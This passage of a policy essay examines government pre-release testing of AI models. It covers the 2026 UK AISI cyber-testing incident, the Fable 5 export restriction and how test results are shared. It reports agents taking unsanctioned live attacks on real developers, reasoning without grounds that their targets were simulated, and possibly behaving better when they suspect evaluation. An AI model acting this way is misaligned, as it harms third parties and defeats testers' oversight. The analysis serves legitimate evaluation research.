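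Such a high figure would still weaken any reassurance from good behaviour. If testers ran 1,000 scenarios with this model and saw no misconduct, the result, taken at face value, would rule out a misconduct rate above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But if suspicion might have changed the model's behaviour, the testers can fully trust only the 40 runs in which it didn't come up, and 40 clean runs rule out only rates above about 7%. The true limit could be higher, because the model may have had suspicions in those 40 runs that it didn't write down.

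Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss than good behaviour, because the model misbehaved even if it thought someone might be watching. Its developer can still argue that it believed the victims were imaginary. The UK institute had to deal with this argument after its own testing went wrong in the summer.

### The cyber testing incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the UK institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, explained that the institute had been comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They later counted 19 separate actions, most of them part of one long sequence, and found no evidence of real-world harm.

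| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also puts the number of affected Mythos 5 runs at nine. That is 21% of the 43 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. The interval assumes that the runs were independent, but they weren't, because some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left online. None of the other models' 44 runs was affected, but if those models shared a true rate of 5%, that result would still occur about one time in ten.

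The institute accepted some of the responsibility, writing that "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour" to some degree. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and opened internet access so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and it had not told them to stay away from outside targets. It had no system for watching the evaluation live, so the alert came from its general security monitoring. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and admitted that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough.

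Some of the instructions were also wrong and led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going out of bounds. In a separate count, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with faulty instructions. The institute suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also went out of bounds in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

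Another tester had the same problem as the UK institute. In September, Anthropic examined four incidents at one of its evaluation partners, where a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, so its behavior was more excusable than in the British test.

#### Two explanations

Anthropic and the institute published separate analyses on 23 October. Anthropic called the model's conduct in the most serious run "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It then replayed that run many times from different points, without real internet access. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays that started from early points. That figure fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people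 might be harmed.

Once the attack was under way, a reminder made little difference. Mythos 5 stopped by itself in 2% of replays from the middle or end of the attack, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic hypothesizes that the model builds up "momentum". If that's right, a warning at the start of a task would be much more effective than one halfway through.

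These percentages come from replays, so they don't estimate how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use. Another Claude model made up the outside world's responses, and Anthropic relied on automated classifiers that it couldn't fully check by hand. Anthropic said the protections on its public model, Fable 5, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. This is plausible, but flagging the behaviour doesn't make the underlying model behave any better.

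The institute used simulated copies of the original evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, the model often argued wrongly that a target was simulated but never argued wrongly that one was real.

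An honest mistake would probably produce some errors in both directions, so the pattern is fairly strong evidence that the model wasn't simply confused. The institute said the pattern could indicate "motivated reasoning", but that confirming this would take further experiments and information about the model's training that the institute didn't have. Developers decide whether to share that information, so the access terms limited what the government could find out about its own incident.

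Anthropic and the institute differ most over the newer models. In Anthropic's replays, models including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 began the attack 0% to 13% of the time, and the company suggests better alignment training may have helped. The institute points out that newer Anthropic models also wrote more often that they might be under evaluation. The low rates could come from better training, awareness of a possible evaluation, or both.

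The institute's caution seems right. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the more flattering explanation, though the institute also had a reputation to protect, because its configuration had helped cause the incident. Separating the explanations would require changing how strongly a model suspects it is being tested without changing its training. METR is to review the incident independently, and the institute is giving it transcripts and access.

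Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found similar problems in models from other companies, so the advice applies beyond Mythos 5.

#### Changes to the tests

After the incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It also searched around 40,000 old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. It had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments. It had also promised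 extra checks that each task is correctly described and solvable by the intended route.

The institute used a safer design to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Language models simulated the scenario, including every response from the outside world, so nothing Astra did could reach a real person. The testers switched off the cyber filters to see what Astra would attempt without them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

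This is one of the year's more informative pre-release results because it concerns a specific failure that had already happened outside a simulation. The comparison with older models also helps put the rate in context. But a model may more easily recognise a fully simulated world as fake. Testers now have to trade realism against safety, and after July the institute had good reason to put safety first, even if that made the evidence somewhat weaker.

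### Measuring plutonium and measuring a model

AI test results are harder to relate to harm than nuclear measurements are. Nuclear inspectors measure a plutonium balance in kilograms and can compare it with the significant quantity, 8 kg, which could be enough for a bomb. No agreed figure relates an AI test result, such as 22 steps on a cyber range, to an amount of damage. The institute recognised this in 2024, when it began working on thresholds that would link particular capabilities to particular routes to harm.

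Errors are also harder to quantify in AI testing than in nuclear safeguards. Inspectors can calculate how often a plutonium balance will raise a false alarm or miss a theft. AI testers can do this for sampling error, but usually can't for the elicitation shortfall, which makes a model look weaker than it is. Unlike plutonium, a model may also perform differently because it is being tested, and so appear less capable.

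AI tests come closest to nuclear material accounting when they compare models under the same conditions. The AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If a low budget or an unrealistic cyber range affects all the models similarly, part of the error cancels out. Some error remains because a set of tools may suit one company's models better than another's.

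A report on an AI test would need to give more than the number of attempts to state its limits of accuracy as nuclear inspectors do. It could also give the token budget, the scores at several budgets and the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested. Readers would then at least know how thorough the testing was.

They would also need to know when the test was done. An inspector who measures a sealed container of plutonium again a year later should get nearly the same result. Testers who return to an old model with better software and ten times the budget may find that it can do things it failed at before, even though its weights haven't changed. A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability should therefore come with a date for repeating the test, especially if the model's weights are public.

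## Who receives the findings and what follows from them

Setting a date to repeat a test helps only the people who see the result. The developer and officials in the testing institute's own government usually see it first. A partner institute may also see it if the two institutes tested the model together. The public sees only what the others decide to release.

### From the tester to the public

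In the 2025 work on model protections, the UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Developers who voluntarily submit a model can reasonably expect this kind of feedback, which is a large part of what they get in return. Executive Order 14409 makes it less certain, because the director of the NSA decides when officials may share the new classified assessments with developers and researchers, as Senator Ted Budd noted in his *CAISI Letter* (2026). A company could therefore submit a model and learn only part of what the government found. Officials may have good reasons to hold results back, for example if a model has found a flaw in software that agencies still use.

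The American and British institutes sometimes pool their results, as they did in their joint reports of 2024. It is less clear whether the British institute receives the findings when only the American one has tested an unreleased model, especially since the White House asked developers to keep new models from British testers until US government testers had finished.

The US centre keeps its memoranda private, so outsiders can't check whether a developer may read a draft report, remove trade secrets or stop publication. The UK institute withheld the name of the company behind DERWENT, which shows that confidentiality can limit even a published result. But it also published an unflattering result about OpenAI's Astra and a detailed account of its own failed cyber test. OpenAI either had no power to block the Astra report or chose not to use it, and readers can't tell how many other reports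 were never published.

### The developer's account and the institute's

An institute's own report usually contains much more about the government's test than a system card does. The "External testing" section of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview takes up less than a page. The UK institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the number of attempts and states that the simulated network had no active defenders, both of which affect how worried a bank should be.

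Findings can also reach the public after a model's release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 with its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days later, the company expanded the card's section on alignment, adding that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. The AI Security Institute published its finding about Astra's unsanctioned attacks on 28 September.

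OpenAI's warning was sensible but general, whereas the institute identified a specific behaviour and found that it had become more frequent. A company deciding whether to let Astra work on its software would have wanted this result at launch, but it came 25 days later, even though the institute had tested the model before release.

For Claude Fable 5, the public has only the developer's account. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's protections without finding a universal jailbreak. It does not say how many of those hours the governments contributed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that researchers at the US centre had tested the protections and agreed that they were "extraordinarily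 strong".

The US centre had reportedly stopped publishing by then, and the UK institute's list of publications up to late October includes no report on Fable's protections. Anthropic's summary is probably accurate, since misquoting a government that had just forced the product offline would be reckless. But the description "extraordinarily strong" is given without the number of attempts or the failure rate.

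### The US centre stops publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told the US centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. The pause would last while the government implemented the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the story. The sources named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction, and expected the centre to continue its evaluations internally. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, saying that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

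Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, on 26 June. He supported a larger role for the NSA but asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", partly because of competition with China. The centre's public reports had exposed security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, and he thought such reports helped American companies avoid unsafe Chinese products. His letter shows that at least one senator had raised the matter before August, when the first questions from Congress came according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November.

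The halt had at least one exception. In July, about six weeks after the reported instruction, the two institutes published their joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability. There is no reason to doubt the result. But if the centre publishes its results on Chinese models and withholds those on American ones, foreign readers will get a flattering picture of American AI even when every published figure is correct.

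The official reason for the pause has also become less convincing, because the departments finished the voluntary framework by 1 August and the Associated Press was still reporting in November that the centre had stopped publishing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration also refused to give a non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

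### Budget, leadership and the White House

The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been acting director, as ABC News reported.

The centre formally belongs to the Commerce Department, but its staff may now also answer to the White House. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October Reuters relayed a similar account from The Information. An unnamed White House official said the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.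 An unnamed Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre six months earlier.

If the Commerce official was right, Cairncross was already helping to run the centre when he reportedly told it to stop publishing. These claims all come from anonymous sources, though the sources are in different parts of the government and their accounts are consistent. The information about the centre's budget and its lack of a permanent director doesn't depend on them.

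Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could politicise the centre's work, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. None of these reports gives an example of an official changing a result. The evidence so far shows officials withholding results. That is less serious than falsifying them, but outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart.

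The more favourable reading is that the centre, a small office with no permanent leader, needs powerful supporters, and that moving closer to the president could give it more influence and perhaps more money. The White House official quoted by The Information said that coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need for the move. At least one large developer, OpenAI, had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

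Both readings could be correct. Moving the centre closer to the White House may help the US government use the results while making them less convincing as assurance to anyone else. A director who can meet the National Cyber Director has a better chance of getting a dangerous flaw fixed, but the same access would make a French official less willing to believe the centre when it praises an American model.

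### What developers do with a bad result

An adverse finding is a test result that shows a dangerous capability, a weak protection or unsafe behaviour. Under the voluntary agreements, a developer that receives one can fix the problem, delay the release or go ahead anyway.

Fixes are the easiest result of testing to document. OpenAI repaired the flaws that the US centre found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and Anthropic restructured its protections after government testers exposed a general weakness. Companies like to publicise fixes, so the public record probably overstates how often a finding leads to one. Still, these repairs are the best evidence that the tests do some good.

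Clear examples of delay are harder to find. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public because of its large increase in capabilities, but the company presented this as its own decision. In June 2026 OpenAI showed the government what its GPT-5.6 models could do and then, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners. OpenAI did not say that a failed test had prompted the request.

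Some developers have released models despite bad test results. In the 2024 joint test, publicly known jailbreaks got past the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's built-in protections in most cases, and Anthropic still released the model. The UK institute's pre-release tests found more unsanctioned attacks with OpenAI's Astra than with its predecessors. OpenAI released Astra, though the institute may not have finished its analysis by launch day.

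The two releases show that an adverse finding has no automatic consequence, though neither was necessarily irresponsible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much less capable of hacking than today's models, so a jailbreak gave an attacker less help. The institute had tested Astra with its cyber filters off, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the company had significantly strengthened the protections on the released version. In June 2026 the US government imposed a severe consequence on Anthropic without using the testing agreements.

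### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, offered as Fable with strong protections for general use and as Mythos with fewer protections for selected partners. The later 5.1 versions followed the same arrangement.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

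#### The trigger

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's protections. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government received their report within days of the launch.

Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. Many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but others agreed with its general point. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* noted that the capabilities in Amazon's report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge.

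Anthropic had itself warned that models of this class could do great damage in the wrong hands, and administration officials took Amazon's report as a worrying sign that someone would soon gain access to those abilities. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official similarly said that the company hadn't taken the request seriously enough.

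Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter contained no specific details. The two accounts are compatible, because officials could have demanded a fix by telephone and the company could have thought the evidence too weak to justify withdrawing a product.

Part of the problem was that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same things. It might score higher on ease of use, since Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some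 code and fix its flaws. A shared scale would at least have given the two sides specific points to argue about. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, several of which sell AI models, so a government would need to check where they set the thresholds.

#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. He cited two authorities, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent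 for using them to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

Anthropic was also probably not exporting anything. A user in Canada who asks Fable a question receives an answer, but not the model's weights or source code. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay casts doubt on this reply by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from a finished program. Engineers can do that with great effort, yet the rules don't count giving the finished program to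 a foreigner in the United States as an export. The analogy is strong, though distilling a model may be a good deal easier than reconstructing a large program.

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked Lutnick to explain the decision. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked which evaluators prepared the technical evidence, whether the department had held other models to the same standard, and whether it had first sought a voluntary fix. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive.

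#### How it ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted partners, including their foreign employees. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day after 18 days offline.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also made Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that he gave no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or an appeal.

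#### The part that government testing played

The government's pre-release tests don't seem to have caused the restriction. Every public account traces it to Amazon's report, which came after launch. According to Anthropic, both governments had helped test Fable's protections in the preceding weeks, but this did not prevent the restriction. The testers had found no universal jailbreak, which is consistent with Amazon finding a narrow one a few days later.

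Testing played a part in ending the restriction. The US centre examined both the old and the new protections before the controls were lifted. If Anthropic reported its view correctly, the centre thought even the old protections, which had caused the alarm, were extraordinarily strong. That makes the original order look harder to justify. But the centre belongs to the department that issued the order, and it published nothing about its tests, so outsiders can't tell whether its results persuaded Lutnick or supported a deal he had already decided to make.

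### Whether a developer can still refuse

Trump's order of 2 June disclaimed any mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Ten days later his Commerce Secretary forced a new model offline. The Secretary afterwards wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as a licensing authority would.

In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a person familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. In July, CNBC cited two unnamed people who said the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House called participation voluntary.

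Companies face financial pressure to accept voluntary tests. If refusing a government test raised the chance of an 18-day shutdown by ten percentage points, the expected loss would be nearly two days of worldwide sales, not counting customers who leave for good. A company may lose no sales if the test runs while it finishes its own preparations. In its settlement with the government, Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models, along with dedicated staff and computing power for testing.

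However, Anthropic had let the government test Fable. The administration says it issued the order because Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw a model that was already on sale. The government has shown that it can override a release decision, but it hasn't publicly punished anyone for declining a test. Its legal authority to override a release is also doubtful, and a court could still rule against it.

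The US government's review is formally voluntary, but a large American developer with a model as capable as Mythos probably cannot refuse it in practice. A smaller company with a weaker model may still be able to refuse, and the UK institute cannot put comparable pressure on anyone.

This kind of pressure may also make developers less frank. WANO's leaders defend secrecy because, they say, plant staff would otherwise hide their mistakes. An AI company that expects a bad result to lead to a shutdown has a similar reason to give testers less time, fewer internal documents and no list of known weaknesses. A formal licensing system would create some of the same temptation, but companies could at least read the rules and appeal decisions.

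Obedience also does not guarantee good relations with the whole government. On 1 September Lutnick said that Anthropic had "done what we asked" and that he trusted it. Two days later a senior Pentagon official said the company was still a "supply chain risk" for defence, according to *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). That label came from a separate dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A foreign observer would find it hard to tell whether a given US action against the company was prompted by a danger in its models or by a quarrel with its managers.

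### Publication and referral in the nuclear system

An OSART report becomes public after 90 days unless the host country objects. The US centre has no such deadline, and US officials reportedly stopped it from publishing its reports. Even a developer that wanted the centre to publish a good result might therefore have to publish its own summary, as Anthropic did.

The difference is larger for adverse findings. IAEA inspectors can't punish a state. Only the Board, made up of many governments, can refer a case to the Security Council, and it must first give the state a chance to respond. In Anthropic's case, one department issued the order, tested the repair and decided when the company could resume sales. But the American method was much faster. Fable went offline the same evening, while a referral to the Security Council may never lead to sanctions.

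## What other governments and outsiders can learn from a test

When the US government forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026, customers in every country lost access at once. The US centre published nothing about its tests of the model, so other governments had little public evidence for judging whether the danger was real. Officials in Ottawa could read Anthropic's statement but, unlike those in Washington, couldn't compare it with the centre's results.

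### Five audiences

The government that runs a test knows the most about it, because its officials can see the scores, read the transcripts and ask the testers how much time they had. They still have to trust that the developer will release the version it supplied and has told them about any more dangerous model it is keeping to itself.

When two institutes test a model together, as the British and American ones did in 2024, one sees nearly as much as the other. If only one runs the test, the other sees only what its partner sends and has to trust the partner's methods as well as the developer.

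An ally without access, such as Germany or Australia, learns only what others choose to share about a test. Its officials can read the published reports and system cards. They can also ask their British or American colleagues for more, and may get it in confidence.

Chinese officials can read the same publications, and China's intelligence services may find out more. But to rely on a published result, those officials have to believe that American testers were honest about American companies, or that British testers were honest about an ally's companies.

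The public mostly sees the developer's system card and press coverage. Some researchers can repeat parts of a test once the model is released. Everyone else has to trust the developer, the institute and often a journalist's summary of their findings.

Some of this inequality is deliberate. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute on the website of the country's industry ministry (ISED), proposes different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. Testers who find a jailbreak could send the method securely to the developer or to another government's institute, and give the public only a general description of the test. This is sensible, since a full public account would teach people how to carry out the jailbreak. But a rival government is unlikely to count as a trusted body, so it would get only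 the public version, even if the model could be used to attack it.

### What the institutes share with one another

The institutes' main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The US centre founded it in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the members renamed it and the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

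The network has run three joint exercises, mainly to learn how to test. In the late 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model, so they needed no developer's permission. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the results on a public set of school mathematics problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The Americans measured a score of 96.4% and the British 94.8%, but the Singaporeans measured 89.9%.

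The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found the cause. Their software differed in how it picked the answer out of the model's text and in how many tokens it allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On a reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3 for the British team to 82.7 for the American one, which had spent more time improving its instructions.

These teams had the same public model, the same public questions and weekly meetings, and they still disagreed at first. An ally that receives only a score for an unreleased model cannot find such an error. It would also need the code and the transcripts, which developers and testers have more reason to keep confidential.

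The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third covered agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from nine of the ten members, all but the United States. One part, led by Singapore, tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. The UK institute led the other part, on hacking.

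Researchers learned a lot about the tests themselves from the hacking exercise. About half of the runs they scanned included an attempt to open a file that was missing, damaged or in an unexpected format. Failed attempts to reach the internet occurred in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest tasks. A faulty test environment may therefore explain some of what looked like weak hacking. The two models also stopped benefiting from extra tokens before they reached one million, whereas newer models in the UK institute's 2026 study were still improving at 100 million. An ally that based its token limits on the exercise could have found them badly out of date a year later.

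Seah and colleagues call the models A to F, because the purpose was to improve methods. Australia or Kenya can use the lessons to build better tests, but not to decide whether its power companies should buy a particular model. The network's first full guidance document, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced in July, is also about methods, including how to choose benchmarks and get the best performance out of a model.

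The members have promised somewhat more than this, committing at their first meeting to share results from domestic evaluations "as appropriate", as Thurnherr notes in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International* (2025). Thurnherr recommends that the British and American institutes share evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident by default. Once a model is released, they should decide case by case whether to share its pre-release test results. Until then, Thurnherr places test results and access to the model in the most restricted category, which the institutes might share only with particular trusted allies.

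Thurnherr reasons that a leak could help a competitor or a hostile state, and that developers who can't rely on confidentiality may stop cooperating. Both concerns are legitimate. But a warning helps an ally most before release, while the ally can still prepare, and Thurnherr's scheme makes those warnings the hardest to share. Thurnherr asks what Britain and the United States have an interest in sharing, and Germany might reasonably set different limits.

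The UK's AI Safety Institute agreed in April 2024 to share model access with its American counterpart, but its successor's 2026 agreements with Australia and Germany don't mention access. The Australian agreement covers joint research, good testing practice, and information about new capabilities and risks, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The UK and Germany agreed to share evaluation practice, align their research priorities and exchange expertise, in a text reproduced in the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*.

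| Arrangement | Methods | Results | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US, 2024 | Shared | Joint tests; shared research findings | Shared |
| UK and Australia, 2026 | Shared | Information on capabilities and risks; research findings | Not mentioned |
| UK and Germany, 2026 | Shared | No specific promise to pass on test results | Not mentioned |
| International network | Shared | Joint exercises; members' own results "as appropriate" | Not among the commitments |

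In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said that the British institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview had drawn interest from abroad. She wanted the UK to work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). But the UK may not be free to offer them much more than methods, because its own access depends on American developers, whose terms may forbid it to pass anything on.

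### The same test from inside and outside

An example with invented numbers shows how much an outsider loses by not seeing the test results. Suppose that 20% of new models have a serious flaw, and that a test catches 70% of the flawed models but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

Out of 1,000 models, 200 are flawed and 800 are sound. The test misses 60 of the flawed ones (30% of 200) and correctly clears 760 of the sound ones (95% of 800). A tester who sees no adverse finding therefore puts the chance of a flaw at

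60 ÷ (60 + 760) ≈ 7.3%.

Now take an outsider who knows that the test took place but thinks that adverse findings become public only 10% of the time. The test catches 140 flawed models, of which the outsider hears about 14, so 186 flawed models have no published adverse finding. It also raises false alarms on 40 sound models, of which four become public, leaving 796. For a model with no published adverse finding, the outsider's estimate is

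186 ÷ (186 + 796) ≈ 18.9%.

The tester's estimate has fallen from 20% to 7.3%, and the outsider's has hardly moved. They agree about the model and about the quality of the test. The whole difference comes from the outsider's belief about publication:

| Share of adverse findings the outsider expects to become public | Chance of a serious flaw if none appears |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.3% |
| 80% | 10.3% |
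| 50% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 18.9% |
| 0% | 20% |

A partner institute might be near the top of the table if it trusts its colleagues to pass on most bad news. Outsiders would have to be near the bottom for American models that only the US centre has tested, because the centre has reportedly stopped publishing its reviews. The UK institute has published adverse findings, so a higher figure seems fair for its tests, but outsiders cannot calculate that figure without knowing how many such findings the institute has kept private.

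Doubt about whether a test took place has the same effect. If the outsider thinks an institute tests half of all models and publishes half of its adverse findings, they would expect only a quarter of the flaws the test could catch to become public. The outsider's estimate would then be about 17.3%.

The tester's figure also depends on the quality of the test. If evaluation awareness halved the chance of catching a flaw to 35%, then after a clean result the tester's own estimate of the probability of a flaw would be 14.6%.

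A published adverse finding, by contrast, is as reliable for an outsider as for the tester, as long as the institute is equally likely to publish correct findings and false alarms. Secrecy only reduces the number of adverse findings the outsider hears about. In the example, the outsider hears about 14 flawed models and four sound ones, so the chance that a publicly criticised model has a serious flaw is 14 ÷ 18, or about 78%. The tester's calculation, 140 ÷ 180, gives the same result because the publication rate cancels out.

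### What silence can reveal

Two economists argued in 1981 that silence, which the outsider has so far treated as almost uninformative, can reveal a lot. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with closed boxes that could each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can keep quiet, but can't lie, because buyers will count the apples later.

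If the seller says nothing, the buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with some apples, say three, would have gained by announcing "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst consistent with what they have heard, so the seller does best to reveal the exact number.

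Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misreport them. The result requires that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates the process with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, the others average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 would rather reveal theirs too. The rest then average 2.45, and the process continues until only the student with the lowest average has nothing to gain by revealing it.

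In practice, firms often withhold information. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) tried to explain why managers do this even when a competitor couldn't use the information. One explanation is that some managers have no information and can't prove it. Investors can't distinguish these managers from those hiding bad news, so they value both groups' firms somewhere between what each would be worth if investors knew the difference.

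If test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and half of all sellers have no score, Smith's equation gives a cutoff of about 41. Sellers with higher scores reveal them, and sellers with lower scores keep quiet and pass for untested. If only a tenth of sellers have no score, the cutoff falls to about 24, so low scores are easier to hide when more sellers are untested.

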